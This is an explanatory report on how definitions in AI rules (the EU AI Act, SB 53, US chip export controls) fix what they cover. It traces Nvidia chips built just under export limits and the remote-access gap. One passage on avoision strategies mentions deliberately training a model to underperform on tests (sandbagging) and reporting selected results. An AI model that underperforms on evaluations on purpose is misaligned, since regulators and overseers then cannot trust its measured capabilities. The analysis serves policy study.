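# How definitions of prohibited categories decide what AI safety rules cover

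## What a definition does in an AI rule

A rule about artificial intelligence applies only to what its definitions describe. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others, governs "AI systems". It defines that term through seven elements, including that the system runs on machines, has some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce an output. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how to read the definition. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators should take them into account. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, worked through the results. Ordinary spreadsheets fall outside the Act. Logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, falls outside when it is used to make a system run better. On Shrishak's reading, the same method falls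 inside, and brings duties under the Act, when an agency uses it to help decide who is eligible for public assistance.

### Three families of rules

US export controls are the oldest of the rules this report covers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. The list defines which AI chips it covers mostly through numerical limits on measures such as total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and if its die measures 800 square millimetres, its performance density is 6. Nvidia, the dominant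 designer of AI chips, has built products for China that fall just under such limits.

The EU AI Act sorts AI into tiers. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk systems, such as software that decides on public benefits. The Act permits these but places its strictest duties on them. Some other systems have lighter duties, mainly disclosure, and most have none. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of obligations.

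The last family began as voluntary promises. A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The company also writes its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. State laws such as California's SB 53, passed in 2025, now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. SB 53 itself defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a kind listed in the law.

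### The parts of a definition

The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police contains most of the parts that a definition of a prohibited category can have. The technology it covers is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The prohibited act is using the system, so the ban binds the police force that switches the cameras on but not the company that sold them. The Act's other bans, as Shrishak points out, apply to providers too. Qualifiers narrow the ban by time (the identification happens in "real time"), place (a space open to the public) and purpose (law enforcement). Exceptions allow the police to use the system for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The last part gives the decision to a judge or an independent authority,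 who must authorise each use under an exception, although in an emergency the approval may come afterwards.

That ban has no threshold, meaning a quantity at which a rule begins to apply, though thresholds are common in other rules. Under the Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings further duties. SB 53 uses thresholds based on deaths and dollar amounts. Rules also vary in who decides whether they apply. In many high-risk fields, the provider first classifies its own system, and under a safety framework, the company that wrote the threshold also judges whether its model has crossed it.

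Drafters often join these parts, or elements, with "and". For example, suppose a rule bans shops from selling any robot that weighs more than 20 kilograms, moves without a human driver and is for use in homes. The rule's purpose is to keep heavy machines from running into small children. A manufacturer has a 24-kilogram robot that carries laundry around the house.

| Version of the robot | Over 20 kg | Moves without a driver | For home use | Does the rule apply? |
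|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lighter frame, 19 kg | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote worker steers it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same machine, sold "for hotels" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Any one of the changes takes the robot outside the rule, but they differ considerably in cost and in how well they protect the children. A lighter frame needs engineering and makes the robot slightly less dangerous. The remote worker has to be paid and may not be paying attention. The new label costs almost nothing, and people can still buy the robot for their homes.

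The rule covers only what meets all three elements, so adding another with "and" can narrow the rule but never broaden it. The enforcer has to prove every element, while the manufacturer has to defeat only one. If the elements are joined by "or", the enforcer has to prove only one and the manufacturer has to defeat them all. When a category brings relief from some burden, companies want to be in it, and a list joined by "or" gives them several ways to qualify.

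A definition is under-inclusive when it misses cases its purpose covers, as the invented rule does with the relabelled robot. It is over-inclusive when it catches cases its purpose does not cover, such as a 21-kilogram machine that moves slowly and stops when touched. The same definition can have both faults, and moving a threshold to reduce one usually increases the other. Lowering the threshold to 15 kilograms would catch the lightened robot, but also more of the harmless ones.

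### Rules and standards

A limit of 20 kilograms is a bright-line rule, a test fixed in advance. The drafters could instead have banned "unreasonably dangerous household robots", which is a standard that someone has to apply case by case. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) says that a rule's content is decided before people act, whereas a standard's is decided afterwards, in adjudication. In his example of water pollution, a rule might list the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide later which ones those are. The difference is one of degree. If everyone knows that the court will probably rely on a particular government study, the standard already works much like a rule. Official guidelines on a vague term in the AI Act can have a similar effect.

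Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically cost more to create, whereas standards cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. A rule is therefore attractive when it will govern many similar acts, because it only has to be drafted once. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. This is valuable to a chip designer, which can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) before committing to manufacturing. But the company can also use that calculation to see exactly how powerful a chip can be before the rule covers it.

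Tax lawyers know the problem well. People devise complicated schemes to get round simple tax rules, and Kaplow observes that some complexity in the law may then be unavoidable. It may even save money overall, if a more detailed law discourages the schemes. (Detail is a separate matter from timing, in his account: a tax code can be far more finely graded than the verdict of a jury applying an open-ended standard.)

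In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) gave the classic argument against trying to write a rule detailed enough to settle every case. General words have an "open texture", meaning that they plainly cover some cases and only doubtfully cover others. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a motor-car is plainly a vehicle, while roller skates may or may not be. Legislators do not know what combinations of facts will arise, and they have not settled what they want in cases they never imagined. If a child brings an electric toy car, for example, someone must weigh the peace of the park against the child's pleasure. Fixing the meaning of the words in advance makes the rule more certain, but it does so by "blindly prejudging" such cases. Hart thought rules work well where one feature of an act matters so much that few other circumstances could change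 the verdict, as with killing.

A rule can give a bad result even when a case plainly fits its definition. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, which asked about a working military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is hard to see what keeping it out of the park would achieve. Schauer believes that Hart almost certainly took the park example from a real prosecution, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court held that a stolen airplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal statute.

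Unlike anyone in the park example, a company facing an AI rule can design its system around the definition, so borderline cases no longer arise by chance. A standard makes this harder because a court can look at the arrangement as a whole. But under a standard, honest firms cannot tell beforehand whether they comply, and the regulator usually knows far less than the firm about what its system does. Drafters can also write a bright-line rule and add clauses that prohibit circumvention itself.

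### Avoision

Legal scholars use "avoision" for conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion because it follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) applied the idea to the AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They sorted possible avoision strategies by how much of the Act would still apply to a company that used them.

The most ambitious strategies would take a system outside the Act's scope altogether. Under the Act, an AI system must have some autonomy, so a provider might place a person between the model's recommendation and the final decision, then argue that the software only gives advice. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the system may remain almost as dangerous. A provider might also wrap a model in conventional rule-based software, which Yew and colleagues call "reverse AI washing".

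Other strategies use the Act's exemptions. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, without clearly excluding commercial research. A company could therefore classify work aimed at the market as research and publish little of value. Exemptions for open-source releases create a similar opening, for example for a model that is free to download but too expensive for most people to run.

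A company can also remain subject to the Act but seek a category with lighter obligations. It might train a small model to imitate a large one to stay under the compute threshold. It might report only the tests on which its model looks unimpressive, or deliberately train the model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. It might sell an educational product, which could count as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools.

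Yew and colleagues include a behaviour in their taxonomy only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and makes economic sense, for example by saving compliance costs (they cite estimates as high as €400,000 for some systems and models). Intent is the hardest of these tests to apply, because the AI Act is meant both to protect people and to promote innovation. A company that relies on the research exemption can say that it is promoting innovation, regardless of how its conduct affects people's protection.

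Chrysler's PT Cruiser is a historical example of a move into a more lightly regulated category. US law at the time required each manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7, according to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), a vehicle could qualify as a light truck if its design let it perform "at least one of" five functions, one of which was making room for cargo by removing seats to leave a flat floor. Chrysler built the Cruiser on a small car's platform, flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable, and regulators accepted it as a truck. At 27 miles per gallon, it would have fallen just short of the car standard, but as a truck it raised the average of a fleet that included sport-utility vehicles getting 15. "The primary advantage is CAFE," a Chrysler spokesman said in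 2002, referring to the corporate average fuel economy standards, in an Automotive News story that The Autopian quotes. The Environmental Protection Agency still treated the Cruiser as a car for pollution purposes.

The fix was a narrower definition. The old seat-removal clause lapsed after model year 2011, and its replacement covers only vehicles with at least three rows of seats. The Cruiser had two rows, and a spokesman for the highway safety agency confirmed to WardsAuto (*CAFE Changes Stir Debate*) that the vehicle in its existing form would no longer count as a truck.

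Yew and colleagues add that Chrysler imported the vehicle as a passenger car and then removed the seats to avoid a tariff on trucks. They seem to have merged two stories, since that scheme closely matches one the government attributed to Ford. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*, Ford imported cargo vans from Turkey with "sham rear seats" from 2009 to 2013, paid the 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25% duty on cargo vehicles, and removed the seats right after customs. Ford settled in 2024 for $365 million, with no finding of liability.

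*CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs-law blog, stresses that designing a product to fit a cheaper tariff category remains lawful in the United States. The two companies' cases differ partly in their facts and partly in the wording of the rules. The Cruiser had a flat floor and removable seats, which was all the light-truck definition required. According to the government, nobody ever intended to sit in Ford's rear seats. The tariff category covered vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the appeals court in Justia's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2019) held that this phrase required considering intended use.

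The argument about the AI Act rests largely on analogies like the car cases, and cars are quite different from AI. As of mid-2025, Yew and colleagues had found little documented avoision of the Act itself, which was still new, and no court had interpreted it. They accept that some of their strategies may prove implausible once courts do, and that some loopholes lead to useful inventions. The car cases are good evidence that companies will redesign a product around a definition when enough money depends on it, but weaker evidence that a given manoeuvre would succeed in Europe. In one of the paper's own precedents, Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not cover processing on its remote servers, but a district court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

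## Chips built to sit just under US export limits

There are few documented cases of companies designing around the AI Act, but US chip controls have produced a series of them. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security has changed its test for a restricted AI chip several times, and Nvidia has usually had a new product for China ready within months. Nvidia sold these chips openly and designed each one to fit the limits published at the time, so the dispute is mainly about whether the limits were well chosen.

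### Two conditions joined by "and"

The new restriction in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied only to chips that met two conditions. A chip's links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, excluding traffic to volatile memory, which holds the chip's working data. Its speed, calculated in nearly the same way as total processing performance (TPP), had to be at least 4,800. Anyone sending such a chip to China needed a licence, and the Bureau would presume against granting one.

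Training a large model means dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow links sits idle much of the time. The rule's condition on links also excluded gaming cards, which are fast but have no fast connection to one another.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI work, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a speed score of 4,992 (312 times 16). Its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic at the same speed but had links that ran at 400. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 to 400. The H800's speed score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but the rule did not cover it because its links were too slow to meet the other condition.

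The drafters had anticipated that a chipmaker might try to get under the limit with a software cap that customers could remove, so the definition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. Nvidia was responding to that wording when it told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

The definition also relied on the seller, because the Bureau took a chip's speed and transfer rate to be the highest values that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Press reports from late 2022 suggest that Biren, a Shanghai chip designer, tried to use its published figures to avoid the limits. According to the Financial Times, Biren's website listed a transfer rate of 640 gigabytes a second for its BR100 chip before the rule and 576 afterwards. The limits mattered to Biren because it depended on TSMC, the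 Taiwanese manufacturer, and US rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The reports do not establish whether Biren changed the chip or only its description, but under the "programmable" wording, a new description alone should not have exempted the chip. The question lost its practical importance in October 2023, when the Commerce Department put Biren on its Entity List of restricted companies, which meant that restrictions applied whatever its chips' specifications.

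### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best evidence of what the 2022 limits let through comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding all earlier research and experiments. V3 matched leading American models of the time on many benchmarks, and DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on top of it.

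The slower links made extra engineering work for DeepSeek, but a skilled team could handle it. Its engineers avoided splitting single calculations across several chips during training, since that technique needs very fast connections inside each server. They also timed data transfers to overlap with arithmetic and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication.

It is harder to judge how much the H800 contributed to V3, because DeepSeek's parent company had also bought thousands of A100s before any controls existed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

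The Bureau of Industry and Security had dropped the link test well before V3 appeared. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Speed and density

The 2023 rule dropped the condition on links, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* confirms. (The Bureau muddied this slightly. In a reply to one commenter, printed in the same document, it said it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the new definition contains none.) The rule now relied on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of applicable die area. It also spelled out how to calculate TPP:

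TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP is used. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled figure that relies on skipping zeros in the data, but that figure doesn't count under the rule.

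Companies had asked for this precision. Commenters on the 2022 rule complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry. The rule's note on bit length was also awkward, because it used the longest input or output of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading could have doubled a chip's score. The 2023 text uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

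The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

The Bureau explained that it added density to stop buyers from getting round the speed limit with a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a designer divided an H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could wire the four together. But each would still have the H100's density of about 19.4, and the new rule restricts chips at less than a third of that density.

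| TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip going to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Allowed after notice, unless the Bureau objects |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Allowed after notice, unless the Bureau objects |

A chip is covered if it fits any row, and it is subject to the strictest row it fits. Where notice is enough, the exporter notifies the Bureau before the first shipment and waits up to 25 days for an answer.

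The A800 and H800 now failed on speed alone. The A800 exceeded the 4,800 limit by only 192.

### Three chips under three lines

Nvidia's next data-centre chips for China were the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the L20 119.5 trillion and the L2 96.5 trillion. Multiplying these figures, in trillions, by 16 gives TPPs of 2,368, 1,912 and 1,544.

| Chip | TPP | Approximate die area | Density | Closest line | Missed by |
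|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 32, or 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 610 mm² | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 0.07, or 2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 56, or 3.5% |

The chips sit under different limits because their dies differ in size. On a die as large as the H20's, a TPP of 2,400 would mean a density of 2.95, which is below 3.2 but well above 1.6, so the speed limit of 2,400 is what constrains the H20. Its actual density is about 9% below the 3.2 limit. The L20 has a smaller die, so its density would reach 3.2 at a TPP of roughly 1,950, well before its TPP reached 2,400. The L2 is smaller still, and so dense that it would be covered as soon as its TPP reached 1,600. Below 1,600, density does not matter. Each chip delivers more than 96% of the TPP that the rule allows for a die of its size without notice to the Bureau.

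All three lines belong to the band where a company could export after giving notice. If the H20 had been 2% faster, Nvidia would have had to give notice under the rules and wait, and could have been refused. It evidently preferred making the chip slightly slower to going through that process.

Because of the density limit, Nvidia had to use as much scarce, advanced silicon for each H20 as for each H100, although the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP. The H20's die is as large as the H100's, but most of its arithmetic capacity is unavailable.

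### What the formula left out

The H20 nonetheless did very well at running finished models, as opposed to training them, because of its high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The 2022 test had expressly excluded traffic between a chip and its memory, and the 2023 formulas did not include it.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's active weights, the numbers set during training, and perform about two operations with each. When a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights answers a single user, each token requires moving 70 gigabytes and performing 140 billion operations. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. An H100 does the arithmetic almost seven times as fast, but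 its memory delivers only 3,350 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes nearly 21 milliseconds. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster in this example. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reached a similar estimate in November 2023, before the H20 was widely available.

The advantage holds only under some conditions. When an operator serves many users together, the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with each user. By the same simplified calculation, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users for the H20 and almost 300 for the H100. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic, and matching the TPP of one H100 would take six or seven H20s.

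### Gaming cards and the word "marketed"

Gaming cards had been outside the 2022 rule mainly because of their slow connections, so dropping the condition on links could have brought them under the 2023 rule. The Bureau therefore excluded chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. It said the exclusion was meant to keep the new limits from gradually covering more consumer products as they got faster. Gaming chips at or above 4,800 stayed within the definition, but companies could still export them after giving notice.

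Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 the company announced the RTX 4090D for China, which has fewer processing units, a TPP of about 4,707 and a density of around 7.7. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, the density limit of 5.92 would apply and the Bureau would presumptively deny an export licence.

Because the exclusion depends on how the seller designs and markets a chip, the 4090D remains a gaming card under the definition even if a Chinese laboratory fills its racks with them. This resembles the household robot sold "for hotels", although the 4090D's hardware gives its label more support. The card has no fast links and only 24 gigabytes of memory, against the H20's 96, which makes it a poor choice for very large models. The word "designed" also lets the Bureau consider more than the advertising. Still, the Bureau seems to have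 doubted its wording, since it asked the public for better technical criteria when it published the rule.

### A clear test or the wrong one

Nvidia has argued that the government publishes numerical limits so that companies can design chips to stay within them, and that Nvidia did so. This argument has considerable merit. The 2023 rule sorted chips into graded bands, which makes sense only if the Bureau expected companies to keep selling the weaker ones. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023 that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, because most of them would have commercial uses.

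Only days earlier, though, she had said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 clearly fitted that description, but the government did not restrict it for another sixteen months.

Critics reply that compliance proves little if the test measures the wrong thing. They are right about the 2022 rule, and the Bureau in effect agreed within a year. Whether they are right about the 2023 rule depends on its purpose. Most of the Bureau's explanation concerned training frontier models with military applications. The H20 was weak by that standard, so the formula worked fairly well. But the Bureau also wrote of China's "development and deployment" of such models. Deployment means running the models, and the rule hardly limited the H20's ability to do that.

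Running models then became more valuable, because reasoning models such as R1 write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and developers use large quantities of model output for further training. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their H20 orders after DeepSeek's success. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that April. The definition had suited the technology of 2023 fairly well, but it had become under-inclusive even though neither the chip nor the rule had changed.

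### A letter about one chip

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The published thresholds did not change, but Nvidia could no longer rely on them to know in advance whether it needed a licence for a product that had been on sale for about a year. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

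Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The reversal was partial, because Nvidia still needed licences and only expected to receive them. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

Nvidia had meanwhile begun designing chips to fit the new measure. Reuters reported that the RTX 6000D, another chip for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the limit of 1,400 that the US government had set in April. In September, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the chip, according to the Financial Times.

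### The H200 terms

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of a far stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, and of AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details in January.

The H200 still needs a licence, but under the January rule the Bureau no longer presumes denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It now decides those applications case by case.

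| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

In 2022 Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits, but in the January rule the Bureau appears to have set the limits to fit existing chips, since 21,000 is less than half a percent above the MI325X's figure. The January rule also uses "and" to join conditions for relief rather than conditions for restriction, so a company has to meet them all.

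The test now includes memory bandwidth, which critics had asked the Bureau to measure. The definition covers traffic to memory both inside and outside the chip's package. Any memory traffic that an exporter does not count as interconnect bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth, so chipmakers cannot design for memory traffic that counts as neither. But the Bureau added this measure when it decided to allow much more memory bandwidth, and it set the limit 60% above the H20's bandwidth.

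Several of the remaining conditions are directly relevant to the earlier manoeuvres. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. The applicant must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. Before each shipment is exported, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample there, so the manufacturer's published specifications are no longer enough. The total TPP of a chip model sent to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that model the seller has shipped to American customers. Read literally, this sets the limit at zero for a chip made only for China, such as the H20.

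The exporter must also certify that no American order will be delayed, that the buyer is not a military user, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. The Bureau still presumes denial for shipments from other countries.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a Bureau press release, saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The 2022 and 2023 rules had a different aim, and a chip that would count as a leak under that aim may count as a success under the new one.

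### The position in December 2026

Kessler told a House committee in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August and also needed import licences from Beijing. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That is hard to reconcile with the January rule, under which the Bureau still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site in another country.

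The result of case-by-case review also depends on the officials who carry it out. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its most recent quarter, but on 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them, and it left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). The licensing policy remains in force.

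Congress may soon set its own limit on chip sales to China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers had been moving three export-control measures into the annual defence bill since July. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review.

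The B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both of the January limits, so the Bureau currently presumes denial for it. But that is only a policy, and the Bureau changed the corresponding policy for the H200 with immediate effect and without public comment. If the bill passes, the Bureau could not change its Blackwell policy that way while the ban lasts.

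## Renting computing power abroad and the meaning of "export"

US law uses limits on speed and memory bandwidth to determine which chips need a licence, but they need one only when somebody exports them. A Chinese company that rents time on an Nvidia chip in Malaysia does not receive the chip itself, and until November 2026 US law generally did not treat the rental as an export, however powerful the chip was.

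### Goods that move and services that do not

US regulations define an export mainly as sending or taking an item out of the United States. An item can be a physical product, software or "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The controls also cover moving an item from one foreign country to another, called a "reexport", and changing its user or use within a foreign country, called an "in-country transfer".

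Renting fits none of these terms well. The customer sends data to the chip over the internet and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is and keeps the same owner. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. The Bureau similarly took the view that foreigners could run software on American servers without an export taking place, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

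This was a reasonable reading of the word, and little depended on it in 2009, but it later produced an odd result. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company receiving them is elsewhere. The Bureau repeated this in guidance in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. So a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian owner and train the same model.

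### Blackwell chips in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in November 2025. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The roughly 2,300 chips went to a data centre in Jakarta and together had about two and a half times the TPP of the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

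The shipment to Indonesia was an export, but on the Bureau's published view, INF Tech's use of the chips was not. At the time, these chips did not need a licence for Indonesia, where Indosat has its headquarters. Separate controls would have applied if the parties had known that the work was for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence.

### Attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included controls on the weights of some advanced models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider could be aiding a violation if a customer exported a model without the necessary licence, so providers were to ask customers about any plans to export models. The Bureau never enforced the rule.

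In May 2025, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and published guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies. It warned that exporters and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew that a model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The licence requirement still did not cover ordinary commercial training. A military purpose is also hard to prove when the same model can write advertising copy and summarise intercepted messages.

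A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department legal authority to control remote access itself, meaning the use of a controlled item over a network from another location. By 12 November 2026 the bill had passed the House, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). The Bureau announced its own rule a few days later.

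### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, does not treat renting computing power as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips when it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre supplying a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. A licence is also needed if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The Bureau decides applications case by case. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's term for AI, the Bureau said the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries.

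The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power supplied *for* a Chinese company as well as *to* it. This wording should cover many arrangements that use an intermediary. For example, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on behalf of Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the licence requirement still depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside the rule. If so, the rule restricts a Chinese company less when it rents chips in Virginia than when it rents them in Johor.

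In US export law, "knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. A seller with no reason to suspect a Chinese customer still needs no licence under this part of the rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
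|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 |

DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have far exceeded the limit, at about 32 million. But the limit applies to the size of an installation, not how long a customer uses it. V3's training run amounted to about 57 days on the full cluster. On 759 chips, just under the limit, the same run would take about five months, assuming equal efficiency. The rule therefore slows a project of that size more than it prevents it. It is a much greater obstacle to larger models, since a run that needs ten times as much computing would take more than four years on those chips.

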